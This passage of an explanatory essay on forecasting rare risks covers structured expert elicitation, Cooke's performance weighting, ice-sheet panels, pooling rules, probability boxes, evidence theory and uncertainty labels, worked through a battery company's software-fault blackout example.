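*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) describes the last of these in detail. IDEA suits the battery company because the final record still shows who disagreed and by how much. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested it remotely on questions about natural resource management. The pooled answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion removed ambiguities and improved the answers further. Other researchers have since applied IDEA to AI-assisted cyberattacks, where *A Methodology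 for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also explores using language models as estimators.

### Cooke's classical model

The simplest way to combine experts' answers is to weight them equally. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

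For each test question, an expert gives three values that the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should land in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

The calibration score measures how far the actual results depart from this pattern. For N questions, let s be the share of true answers in each bin and p the expected share. The organisers calculate

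D = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

and look up the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by luck (from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). That chance is the score.

Suppose an expert answers 16 questions. If two true answers fall in each outer bin and six in each middle bin, the score is about 0.40. If four fall in each bin, half the true answers are outside the expert's 90% range, and the score drops to about 0.001.

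An expert could score well on calibration alone by giving very wide ranges. The information score is therefore higher for more concentrated answers. It is calculated by comparing each answer with a reference distribution, usually flat, that covers everything the panel considered possible. Doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but any expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. With this cut-off, experts maximise their long-run expected weight only by stating what they believe.

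### The ice-sheet panels

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica could lose ice through processes that scientists understand poorly and have observed for only a few decades. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used Cooke's model to estimate how much this ice loss would raise sea level. They held two two-day workshops in 2018, one with 13 experts in the United States and one with 9 in Britain.

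The experts considered snow accumulation, surface runoff and ice discharge for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentile values for four dates between 2050 and 2300, assuming warming of either 2°C or 5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100. They also estimated how strongly the processes were linked, for example the chance that runoff would be extremely high if discharge was also extremely high.

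Bamber and colleagues removed the answers of two experts who had misread the definitions or the baseline, which left 20 experts. Eight of these scored above the cut-off of 0.01 on the 16 test questions, and two of the eight together received 58% of the total weight. The expert with the highest information score on the test questions had a calibration score of about 0.000007 and received no weight.

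For 2100, the weighted panel gave these contributions from the ice sheets:

| Warming | Median | 95% value |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

For comparison, the IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for a high-emissions scenario roughly similar to the 5°C case. Links between the processes raised the panel's estimates by about 15%. The IPCC later used the panel's results in its low-confidence projections.

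Among the eight experts who passed, it made little difference whether they were weighted equally or by performance. Before adding the recent rate of ice loss, the median for 5°C was 43 cm with performance weights and 46 cm with equal weights. Including the experts who had failed made more difference. In a version that treated the processes as independent, equal weights for all 20 experts gave a median of 81 cm, while the top two scorers alone gave 51 cm.

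The experts estimated total discharge, so their figures include whatever unstated allowance they made for mechanisms that nobody had observed. In their written reasons, the experts named the processes they considered important but did not divide the total among them. A forecaster who wants a separate estimate for an unobserved mechanism therefore needs to ask about it separately.

### Do the weights improve forecasts?

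Good scores on the questions used to set the weights are weak evidence that the weights work, so it is fairer to test them on other questions. Cooke and colleagues did this for 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions, using about 80% of each study's questions to set the weights. On the remaining questions, performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights scoring better in at least 42 studies would be about 2 in 10 million.

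Performance weights scored higher than equal weights overall because they produced narrower ranges. Their calibration was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The gain also depended on having at least one good expert. In studies whose best expert scored above 0.5 for calibration, the combined score for performance weights was 2.1 times that for equal weights, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies.

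Cooke has an interest in the result, and other researchers have been less enthusiastic. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) reanalysed earlier studies, leaving out one question at a time. Both weighting methods beat relying on the best expert, but performance weights lost much of their advantage over equal weights. Data from later studies favour performance weights more strongly, and Cooke and colleagues say those studies were better resourced and documented.

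Even in the later data, individual experts' weights can be unstable. When Cooke and colleagues reset the weights for the ice-sheet panel using different sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the tests validate the method, but not a specific set of weights.

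### What the test questions cannot test

For an unobserved mechanism, test questions measure an expert's general calibration, since nobody has answers about the mechanism itself. One test question from an earlier ice-sheet elicitation asked for the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main glaciers in 2009/10. An expert can judge their uncertainty about this very well and still have no idea how an Antarctic ice sheet would collapse. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* also notes that it can be difficult to check experts against known data when a phenomenon has never been observed and its causes are poorly understood.

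Defenders of performance weights reply that calibration is a lasting trait of the expert. Cooke and colleagues tested the alternative, that differences in scores come from passing influences such as tiredness, distraction or an unlucky choice of questions. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, creating 1,000 artificial panels for each study. The real panel's average calibration exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the 2 or so, perhaps 3, expected if the differences were only noise.

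They add that weighting experts equally also means assuming that the scores cannot usefully distinguish them. About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed a standard statistical test of calibration on questions from their own field.

This reply is convincing for the test questions, and it is a good reason to give little or no weight to people who are overconfident about things anyone can check. But the shuffling only compares test questions with each other, so it cannot show that the trait carries over to a process nobody has seen. An expert with twice the weight does not necessarily know twice as much about a grid in a state no grid has ever been in.

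The battery company can narrow the gap by choosing questions close to the mechanism. It could ask the experts to predict the results of the next ten bench trials, or to estimate how far the grid's frequency fell during a past disturbance whose records they have not seen. Good answers would not settle step 3, but they would be more relevant to it than good answers about the number of customers on the grid.

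### Asking for ranges of probability

Some experts find any single probability misleading when they know little about a risk. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) let experts give a range of probabilities instead. They asked about five possible changes: a near-shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions.

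The experts completed an interactive questionnaire on their own between October 2005 and April 2006. For each change they chose to assess, they first said whether it was more likely than not to be triggered, and then ruled out verbal labels that did not fit their view. They then gave a lower and an upper probability for each of three levels of warming. "Triggered" meant that the change had started or become inevitable by 2200, even if it would take much longer to finish.

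Of the 52 participants, 43 gave probability ranges, and a third of these ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. Kriegler and colleagues averaged the ranges from the participants who rated themselves most knowledgeable on each topic, and calculated the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes. The lower bound was 0.16 for warming of 2 to 4°C above the level in 2000, and 0.56 for more than 4°C. These figures allow the experts' weights to vary widely. With equal weights, they rise to 0.36 and 0.69. The upper bounds were practically 1, so they don't usefully limit the probability.

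Asking experts about a particular disaster can make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues think that asking for probability ranges reduces this bias, because an expert can show concern with a high upper bound and doubt with a lower bound of zero. Participants gave a lower bound of zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium and 10% for high.

The questionnaire let experts decline to give a probability, and some declined for a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation because they considered it very unlikely. Leaving these experts out of the average can push it upwards. An organiser should therefore ask whether an expert declined because the event seemed too unlikely to bother with or because its probability seemed impossible to know.

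### Combining three answers about the grid

Suppose the battery company asks three outside experts about step 3, and after discussion they put the chance that grid protection fails at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3. If the other two steps stay at 1% and 20%, the first expert's answer implies a 0.6% chance of a blackout over ten years, and the third's implies 16.5%. Three common pooling rules give different results:

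| Rule | Step 3 | Blackout within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.12 | 6.9% |
| Median | 0.05 | 3.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.06 | 3.4% |

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the experts has the correct account of the grid and each is equally likely to have it. High answers dominate the mean. The third expert contributes 0.10 of the 0.12, and the mean would hardly change if the first expert had said 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

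The median is unaffected by how far the highest and lowest answers lie from the middle. If the third expert had said 0.9, the median would still be 0.05. This insensitivity is useful when someone has misplaced a decimal point, but it also discards a warning from the only expert who has noticed a fault in the protection system.

To take the geometric mean of odds, the company converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability. This makes sense if all three experts are estimating the same value and are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. A very low answer can lower the result a lot. If the first expert had said 0.0001, the pooled figure would fall from about 0.06 to 0.013, and an answer of exactly zero would make it zero whatever the others said. Kriegler and colleagues compared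 several rules and found that averaging the probabilities was the most robust to outliers.

The company should choose a rule after finding out why the experts disagree. Suppose the first expert believes that the grid always keeps enough reserve power, and the third believes that it often falls short on spring nights. They have different accounts of the grid, so the arithmetic mean of 0.12 is the easiest to defend until the grid operator's records show who is right. The board should still see all three answers, because none of the experts gave 0.12. The evidence grade for step 3 stays at "very low", since pooling adds no evidence.

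Combining ranges for an uncertain quantity is easier to get wrong. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider unlikely. Cooke and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the full probability distributions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their median estimates was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. (Kriegler and colleagues could average the endpoints because theirs were limits on the probability of a single event.)

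### Shared sources, panel selection and group pressure

All three pooling rules treat each expert's estimate as separate evidence, which overstates the evidence when experts rely on the same source. Suppose the experts who said 0.01 and 0.05 both started from the company's simulation, while the third used records from another grid. The company could average the first two to get 0.03, then average that with 0.3 to get 0.165 instead of 0.12. To find such overlaps, the organisers have to ask what evidence each expert used.

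Agreement between separate panels can have the same weakness. Bamber and colleagues' American and European panels broadly agreed, which suggests that the result did not depend much on which experts took part, but both panels drew on much the same research.

The choice of panel matters too. Bamber and colleagues looked for researchers with recent publications on ice sheets, sought a balance of age, gender and specialism, and avoided inviting several people from one group. Of the nine invited experts who did not take part, four could not attend and five did not want to. Participation in Kriegler and colleagues' study was also voluntary, and they acknowledge that it may have attracted people more worried about tipping points. *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* notes that many climate experts reject Delphi surveys, and that those who take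 part disagree too much to reach a consensus.

In Bamber and colleagues' experience, a panel needs at least about six people, and members beyond 20 add little. The battery company's panel of three is too small by this standard. The company should also avoid filling the panel with engineers who proposed the hazard or staff who designed the grid's protection, since each group has a reason to defend its earlier work.

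Discussion can produce agreement for bad reasons, such as when a junior engineer does not want to contradict the head of grid operations. Private second answers reduce this pressure but do not remove it if people remember what the head said. Discussion does not always make people overconfident, though. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, which covers risks to bays in New Zealand, found that group answers were more consistent than individual ones but also more uncertain. The organisers should keep both rounds of answers. If the three grid experts had started at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3 and all ended at 0.05, the organisers should also record which argument changed their minds. If nobody can name one, the first answers are probably a better guide to how much the experts disagree.

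## Combining the mechanism with the rest of the forecast

The battery analysts now have numbers for every step: 3 faulty updates expected in ten years, a 0.2 chance that each switches all the sites, and three experts' answers for grid protection. They still have to combine the faulty update with the known causes, which have a 2% chance of producing a loss of at least 100 million euros.

Adding the two percentages would count some cases twice, because both kinds of loss could happen in the same ten years. If m is the ten-year probability of a blackout from a faulty update, and the known causes are independent of it, the chance of at least one such loss is:

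1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − m)

| Expert | Chance that protection fails | Blackout from a faulty update | Total with known causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Second | 0.05 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Third | 0.3 | 16.5% | 18.1% |

The board will use the forecast to decide whether to pay a supplier 4 million euros for a safeguard that removes the mechanism by stopping the sites from all switching at once. If a blackout costs 100 million euros, the safeguard pays for itself when m is above 4%. The first two experts' figures are below 4% and the third's is far above it, so how the analysts report the disagreement could determine whether the board buys the safeguard.

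### One weighted average

The simplest report is a single number. With equal weights, the experts' figures average 6.7% for the faulty update and 8.5% in total. (Averaging their answers for step 3 first gave 6.9%. The 6.7% is more accurate, because whichever expert is right about the grid is right for all 300 updates, so the averaging should come last.)

The third expert supplies 5.5 of the 6.7 percentage points. Without that expert, the average would be 1.8%, and the board would have no reason to buy the safeguard. A board that reads only "8.5%" cannot tell that the figure depends so heavily on one person.

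### Logic trees

Earthquake analysts do the same averaging with a diagram called a logic tree. Each fork is a choice between models or between values of a parameter, and each branch has a weight for how likely that choice is to be correct. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the weight of one complete model. The hazard is the weighted average of all the models' estimates. In the battery case, the tree would have one fork for step 3, with three branches weighted one-third each.

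Logic trees also give analysts a routine way to include an unobserved mechanism. A fault with no recorded earthquakes may still be active, because written records cover only a few centuries and a fault can be quiet for thousands of years between large ruptures. Zanetti explains that analysts who are unsure whether a fault is active can put a model with the fault on one branch and a structurally different model on another. The weight they give to the fault being active is called its probability of activity. If that probability is 0.3, and an active fault would have a 10% chance of causing a damaging earthquake within 50 years, the fault adds about 3 percentage points to the 50-year hazard.

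The 3% is a reasonable figure for an insurer with thousands of buildings near many such faults. But it is not right for this fault on either branch, since the chance is 10% on one and zero on the other. Someone deciding whether to dig a trench across the fault to look for signs of old ruptures needs to see the 0.3 and the 10% separately.

The same thing happens when models disagree about an observed quantity. Italy's new national hazard model combines eleven models of how often earthquakes occur. For magnitude 4.5, their estimates run from about 3 to 17 earthquakes a year, and the weighted average is about 5.7. The two models the expert panel rated highest give about 4.75 and 6.1. Zanetti would report both figures. He points out that an expert who thinks one of these two models is right has no reason to believe a figure halfway between them. Engineers nearly always use the mean anyway, because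 it is easy to calculate and to compare with costs.

Analysts can revise the weights with Bayes' rule as new data arrive, although Zanetti says they rarely do. For an unobserved mechanism, the weights can change very little. If the battery company sent another 300 updates without a blackout, the weight on the third expert's branch would fall only from 33% to 30%.

### Separate forecasts with and without the mechanism

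The analysts could instead give the board two forecasts, one of 2% without the faulty update and one of 2.6% to 18.1% with it. The board can then see what the records support, and if it buys the safeguard, it can use the first forecast without a new calculation.

Readers may mistake the two forecasts for rival estimates of the same thing. The 2% forecast assumes that a faulty update cannot cause a blackout, which nobody has shown to be true of this company. A manager who does not want to spend 4 million euros can still quote the 2% and call it the evidence-based figure. Presenting two forecasts also leaves the board to weigh them, which the analysts are better able to do.

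### Probability boxes

A probability box preserves the disagreement among experts without weighting their views. It gives an upper and a lower bound on the probability of exceeding each possible loss, so that every expert's full distribution fits between them. The IPCC has built such boxes for sea-level rise.

To draw one, the battery analysts need more than the 100-million threshold. Suppose known causes have a 9% chance of costing more than 20 million euros and a 0.1% chance of costing more than 300 million, and half of all blackouts would cost more than 300 million:

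| Loss over ten years | Known causes only | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 million | 9% | 9.5% | 24% |
| More than 100 million | 2% | 2.6% | 18.1% |
| More than 300 million | 0.1% | 0.4% | 8.7% |

The upper bound is about two and a half times the lower bound for the smallest loss, and more than twenty times for the largest. The experts' disagreement therefore matters little for the company's ordinary reserves but a great deal for its insurance against extreme losses. A single average would not have shown this difference.

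A box does not show where between the bounds the truth is likely to be, even if the analysts have an opinion. The bounds can also look firmer than they are. These bounds come from three experts, and a fourth who put step 3 at 0.5 would raise the middle upper bound from 18.1% to 27.4%.

### Storylines

A storyline describes one physically possible course of events and gives no probability for it. The battery engineers might write that at 3 a.m. on a Sunday in April, the company sends an update that reverses one setting. Within a second, 400 sites go from charging to discharging. Few large power stations are running, so the grid's frequency jumps, generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the region loses power for nine hours. The company has a corrected update ready within 20 minutes but cannot send it, because the blackout has also cut off communication with the sites.

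The engineers might not have noticed that last problem if they had only multiplied probabilities. The company could fix it cheaply with backup power for the communication links, whatever the chance of a blackout turns out to be. Storylines are useful for finding weaknesses like this and for planning a response.

Storylines are much less useful for deciding whether to spend 4 million euros, since the board would have to guess how likely the story is. It would probably guess too high, because a disaster usually seems more likely once someone has described it in detail. A storyline therefore works better when it comes with an estimated probability.

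### Belief and plausibility

The experts' range of 0.6% to 16.5% shows that they disagree, but not how much anyone knows. Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, uses two numbers to describe how much is known about a claim. Belief is the weight of evidence for the claim, and plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains the difference between belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Only one face is certain to be a star, so belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The two blank faces are ruled out, so plausibility is 4/6. The gap between these values comes entirely from the three unseen faces. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, based on the faces you have seen.

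Lohn writes such a judgment as three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for, the evidence against, and ignorance. For the die, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, so very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] give 25%, but someone with the first set has complete evidence and thinks the event is fairly unlikely, while someone with the second knows almost nothing.

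Triplets can help the battery board see why its experts disagree. Suppose that of every 100 hours in which the company might send an update, studies show that grid protection would fail in 1 and hold in 70, and nobody has studied the other 29. The triplet for step 3 is then [0.01, 0.70, 0.29], with a belief of 1% and a plausibility of 30%. The first expert's answer is 1% because it assumes that protection would hold in all 29 unstudied hours, and the third expert's is 30% because it assumes that protection would fail in all of them. The two may agree about the other 71 hours, so the company should study the 29.

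Turning this triplet into a probability is riskier. Lohn's formula gives 1/71, or 1.4%, which is right only if the unstudied hours resemble the studied ones. They may well differ, since engineers tend to study ordinary conditions first. The result can also depend on a tiny amount of evidence. In the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], lowering the evidence against from 0.003 to 0.001 raises the probability from 25% to 50%.

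Combining several people's judgments is harder still. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each judgment is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%, because both have some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the answer depends on how the analyst handles the conflict. Dempster's rule redistributes the conflict in proportion to the other numbers and gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

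The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats 50% as neutral and counts any lower figure as evidence against. This makes little sense for a rare harm. If most people would start from one in 1,000, an expert who says 15% is giving a warning. The rule, applied to the three grid experts with no allowance for ignorance, puts step 3 at about 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the lowest expert's answer.

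Both rules also require the experts' evidence to be independent, and two of the grid experts may have started from the same simulation. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for people who have reviewed the same evidence. If ignorance is zero in every triplet, logarithmic pooling gives 0.06 for step 3, the same as the geometric mean of odds.

Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can lead to strange and varied results, and that no rule is always best. He also says that people may judge belief and plausibility less accurately than probability, because analysts have had more practice with probability. His practical advice, which the battery board could follow, does not depend on any of the rules. He wants decision-makers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

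### Potential surprise

All these methods deal with causes that someone has already named. The economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted a measure that leaves room for causes nobody has named. In his potential surprise theory, people rate how surprised they would be by each outcome, for example from 0 (perfectly possible) to 10 (astonishing), and the ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, argues that this suits risk analysis because an analyst can rate a newly discovered outcome without changing the other ratings, and can include a residual for everything nobody has thought of.

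Probabilities for a complete set of outcomes must add up to one, so an analyst has to decide how much to reserve for unknown outcomes. People tend to reserve too little. When they discover a new outcome, they have to take its probability from the outcomes already on the list, which may make a serious outcome among them look less urgent.

The battery forecast mostly avoids this problem. Its causes are not mutually exclusive, so adding one lowers the chance of no loss without changing the chance of a fire. The board also cannot use surprise ratings to decide how much to pay for a safeguard, because it cannot multiply "6 out of 10" by 100 million euros. Shackle instead expected people to compare the most striking good and bad outcomes of each option. The ratings could still quickly show which causes the board has not taken seriously.

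### Does confidence add anything to a probability?

If the board accepts the average of 6.7%, the standard Bayesian view is that it should treat this figure just like a 6.7% based on thousands of past cases. On this view, a probability already includes the person's doubts, and the right choice is the one with the best expected result. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, quotes the philosopher John Broome on climate policy. Broome accepts that firm probabilities are often missing, but still advises people to stay with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

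A board's decision about whether to pay to avoid a risk implies a probability, even if the board never states one. If it pays 4 million euros to avoid a loss of 100 million, it is acting as though the probability of that loss were at least 4%, and if it refuses, as though the probability were lower. Stating the number makes that judgment easier to check.

Weighting the experts by confidence does not change the choice either. Bradley and colleagues show that a decision-maker who calculates the expected value under each expert's probability, then averages those values weighted by confidence, makes the same choice as one who uses a single averaged probability.

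Bradley and colleagues regard this as a defect because it rules out a kind of caution they find reasonable. Many people who give 50% for both a well-tested coin and an untested one would still rather bet on the tested coin, but a Bayesian with those probabilities must be indifferent. Bradley and colleagues add that a policymaker may reasonably refuse to base an important decision on guesses that someone made up to fill the gaps. The coin example shows that people want to be cautious about thin evidence, but not that this caution would make them better off, and Broome would presumably say that it does not.

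*Confidence in risk assessments* (Rougier, 2019) defines confidence in a way that a Bayesian can accept. Rougier asks experts for a probability and then for a range that they are 90% sure will contain the probability they would give in, say, five years. A narrow range means high confidence. He illustrates the need for this with a scene from the film *Zero Dark Thirty*, in which a CIA officer gives "a soft sixty" per cent that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. "Soft" could mean "at most 60%" or "60%, but I'm unsure". The director has about three weeks to launch a mission, so Rougier thinks the director should have asked how much another week or two of intelligence might change the figure.

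People can check an answer to Rougier's question later, and they can calculate one when there is a record of events. Iceland had 12 large explosive eruptions in 289 years, from which Rougier estimates a 4.2% chance of at least one in the next year. Assuming that eruptions occur at a constant average rate and that his model will not change, he expects with 90% probability that his estimate in 30 years will be between 3.8% and 5.0%. With only one year of records, the same kind of model can give a five-year range of roughly 10% to 80%.

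But a narrow range does not always mean good evidence. The world has had three "super-eruptions" in the past 100,000 years, which gives an annual probability of about 3.5 in 100,000. Rougier's range for this figure is very narrow because another 30 years would add so little to such a long record. The range does not reflect how much the estimate depends on the method. An analysis that also used smaller eruptions put the probability at 5.9 in 100,000, nearly 70% higher.

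The battery forecast has the same weakness. If the grid operator is about to hand over records that will show which expert is right, the analysts should expect their 6.7% to become something between 0.6% and 16.5%. If no records are coming, another year of quiet updates would lower it only to 6.6%. Today's evidence is the same in both cases, so the board can use Rougier's range to judge whether waiting is worthwhile, but not as a substitute for grading the evidence.

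### Higher stakes, wider ranges

Bradley and colleagues want confidence to affect the decision itself. They adopt Brian Hill's model, which starts from nested ranges of probability, like the engineers' ranges for step 3. Wider ranges deserve more confidence. The stakes determine how much confidence the decision needs, and the decision-maker uses the narrowest range that provides it.

They apply this to the IPCC's 2013 findings on how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC had high confidence that the warming was likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, but only medium confidence that it was very unlikely to exceed 6°C. Under Hill's model, someone making a minor decision could rely on both findings, but someone with a great deal at stake could rely only on the first and would have to allow for a higher chance of extreme warming.

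Standard decision theory cannot make this distinction, as Bradley and colleagues show by comparing a nuclear plant that has a small, poorly known chance of an accident with a bus ride without a ticket. If every gain and loss at the plant is exactly 100,000 times as large as on the bus, the theory must recommend the same choice in both cases. A Bayesian can reply that a nuclear accident is too terrible to be honestly valued at 100,000 bus fines. Similarly, if a loss of 100 million euros would threaten the battery company's survival, the board could count it as 200 million, and the safeguard would be worth buying at any probability above 2%. Counting the loss this way expresses caution about its size, but Hill's model adds caution about the quality of the evidence.

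*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of the proposal, argues that the IPCC could not apply it coherently. If the ranges contain possible values of an objective chance, they do not fit climate science, where most probability distributions describe incomplete knowledge. If they contain the authors' degrees of belief, someone has to rank those beliefs by confidence, and nobody has found a principled way to do that. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* that the IPCC used a version of the procedure in its sixth assessment. This shows that authors can follow the procedure, but not that two teams would rank the same probabilities the same way.

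The objection is weaker for the battery company because step 3 is a frequency, the number of failures in 1,000 such disturbances. The engineers can be more or less confident about a frequency without ranking their own beliefs. But a Bayesian would ask them to express that confidence as a probability and average it into a single number again.

### Should the board buy the safeguard?

The safeguard costs 4 million euros. Using the middle expert's estimate of 3%, it prevents an expected loss of 3 million, so the board should not buy it. Using the average of 6.7%, it prevents an expected loss of 6.7 million, so the board should buy it. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.4%, so again the board should not buy it. If the analysts report only one of these figures, their choice of pooling rule determines the board's decision.

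Hill's model also gives two answers. Before consulting the experts, the engineers had low confidence that step 3 was between 3% and 6%, and medium confidence that it was between 1% and 50%. These ranges imply ten-year probabilities of 1.8% to 3.5% and 0.6% to 26%, respectively. If the board thinks low confidence is enough for a purchase of this size, the whole range is below 4% and the board should not buy. If it requires medium confidence, the range extends both below and above 4%, and the board needs another rule. One common rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which here means buying.

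That rule is too cautious to follow on its own. Under it, the board would pay up to 26 million euros for the same safeguard, and money would go to whichever risk the company understands least, even if a well-documented one does more expected damage. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With the three experts' figures, the board should then buy the safeguard if it gives the worst case a weight above about 21%. Bradley and colleagues let the decision-maker choose the rule, the weight and the confidence that the stakes require.

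Working backwards from the price is more useful. The ten-year probability reaches 4% when step 3 is about 0.07, so the board only needs to know whether grid protection would fail in more or fewer than about 7 of 100 such disturbances. The first two experts say fewer and the third says more. The average ten-year probability stays above 4% if the board gives the third expert more than about a 15% chance of being right and divides the remaining weight equally between the first two. With what it knows now, the board has a fairly good case for buying.

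The company may do better to get the grid operator's records before deciding whether to buy the safeguard. Suppose the three experts are equally likely to be right, and the records would show immediately which one is. The company would then buy the safeguard only if the third expert were right, and its average cost, including expected losses, would fall from 4 million euros to about 2.5 million. The records would therefore be worth up to 1.5 million. If getting them took a year and the company kept sending updates as before, they would be worth only about 0.9 million, because a blackout could happen in the meantime.

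The company can reduce the cost of waiting by staging its updates, a tenth of the sites at a time. This delays urgent security fixes, so the engineers do not want to do it permanently, but they could for a year. The board should order the staged updates now, ask the grid operator for the records, and set a date on which it will buy the safeguard if the operator has not answered.

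## Labelling the mechanism as unverified

People who have never met the analysts will read the forecast while the battery company waits for the grid operator's records. An insurer may ask for it, a manager may copy one figure onto a slide, and next year's board may read it. These readers need a label that explains how the estimate for the faulty update differs from the one for fires and storms.

Marzocchi and Montanari argue in a 2026 preprint that a single probability does not show how well founded it is. They call a forecast "complete" if it accounts separately for the hazard's natural variability and the gaps in scientists' knowledge.

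### What the label should contain

A usable label for an unobserved mechanism contains:

- what people have observed and what nobody has observed
- the evidence grade, with the claim it applies to
- the forecast with the mechanism and without it
- the signposts, meaning observations named in advance that would raise or lower the rating

For the battery forecast, the analysts might write:

> The estimated chance of losing at least 100 million euros in the next ten years is 2% from known causes, based on company records, and 8.5% with an unverified software fault included. The second figure is the average of three experts, whose answers give 2.6%, 4.9% and 18.1%. Nobody has seen a faulty update black out a region, but faults got past testing in 3 of 300 updates, and a few controllers switched together in 2 of 10 bench trials. Experts judged the chance that grid protection would fail, and nobody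 has checked that judgment against a real disturbance. The evidence for the software estimate is of very low quality, and the true chance could be higher or lower. The grid operator's records could change this estimate. If protection fails in fewer than about 7 of 100 such disturbances, the ten-year chance of a blackout is below 4%, and the safeguard costs more than it saves.

The word "unverified" is on the same line as the 8.5%, so anyone who copies the line also copies the warning. The signpost includes a number because a signpost without one, such as "more research could change this estimate", would be true of almost any forecast, and the analysts could later claim that almost any result had met it.

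Shorter labels are tempting, but they can easily mislead:

| Bad label | Problem |
|---|---|
| "2%, excluding software risks" | The reader cannot tell whether the missing risk is 0.01% or 10%. |
| "8.5% (low confidence)" | The tag also covers the well-documented fires and storms, and some readers will think it means the loss is improbable. |
| "There is some uncertainty about this forecast" | This is true of every forecast. |
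| "Speculative scenario, included for completeness" | It invites the reader to ignore what may be most of the risk. |
| "A software fault could black out the region and cost over 300 million euros" | It describes an extreme loss without a probability. |

Even a correct grade can mislead if readers do not know which claim it covers. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) gives an example from an IPCC summary. One sentence said that the warming needed to trigger tipping points remains uncertain, but that the risk of crossing several of them rises with temperature, and it ended with "(medium confidence)". Readers could not tell whether the rating applied to the whole sentence or only to the rising risk. The battery analysts would create the same problem if they gave a single grade to both the chance and the cost of a blackout.

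### Words or numbers?

If the analysts had replaced the 8.5% with "very unlikely", the IPCC's term for probabilities up to 10%, many readers would have taken that to mean a much higher probability.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the authors intended, along with the lowest and highest values. One group saw only the words, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each probability term.

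Only 6% of the words-only group's ranges for the four main terms, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", fell entirely within the IPCC's definitions. Access to the table raised this to 13.5%. About half the volunteers in each of these two groups gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10%.

To get enough examples of the negative terms, the researchers rewrote four sentences, producing awkward phrases such as "very unlikely that hot extremes... will not continue". The awkward wording could have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

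A later study repeated the comparison in 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in every sample interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%, although the IPCC defines it as over 90%. When every sentence gave the numerical range beside the term, more people understood the term as intended. For the most extreme terms, that share doubled from a small minority.

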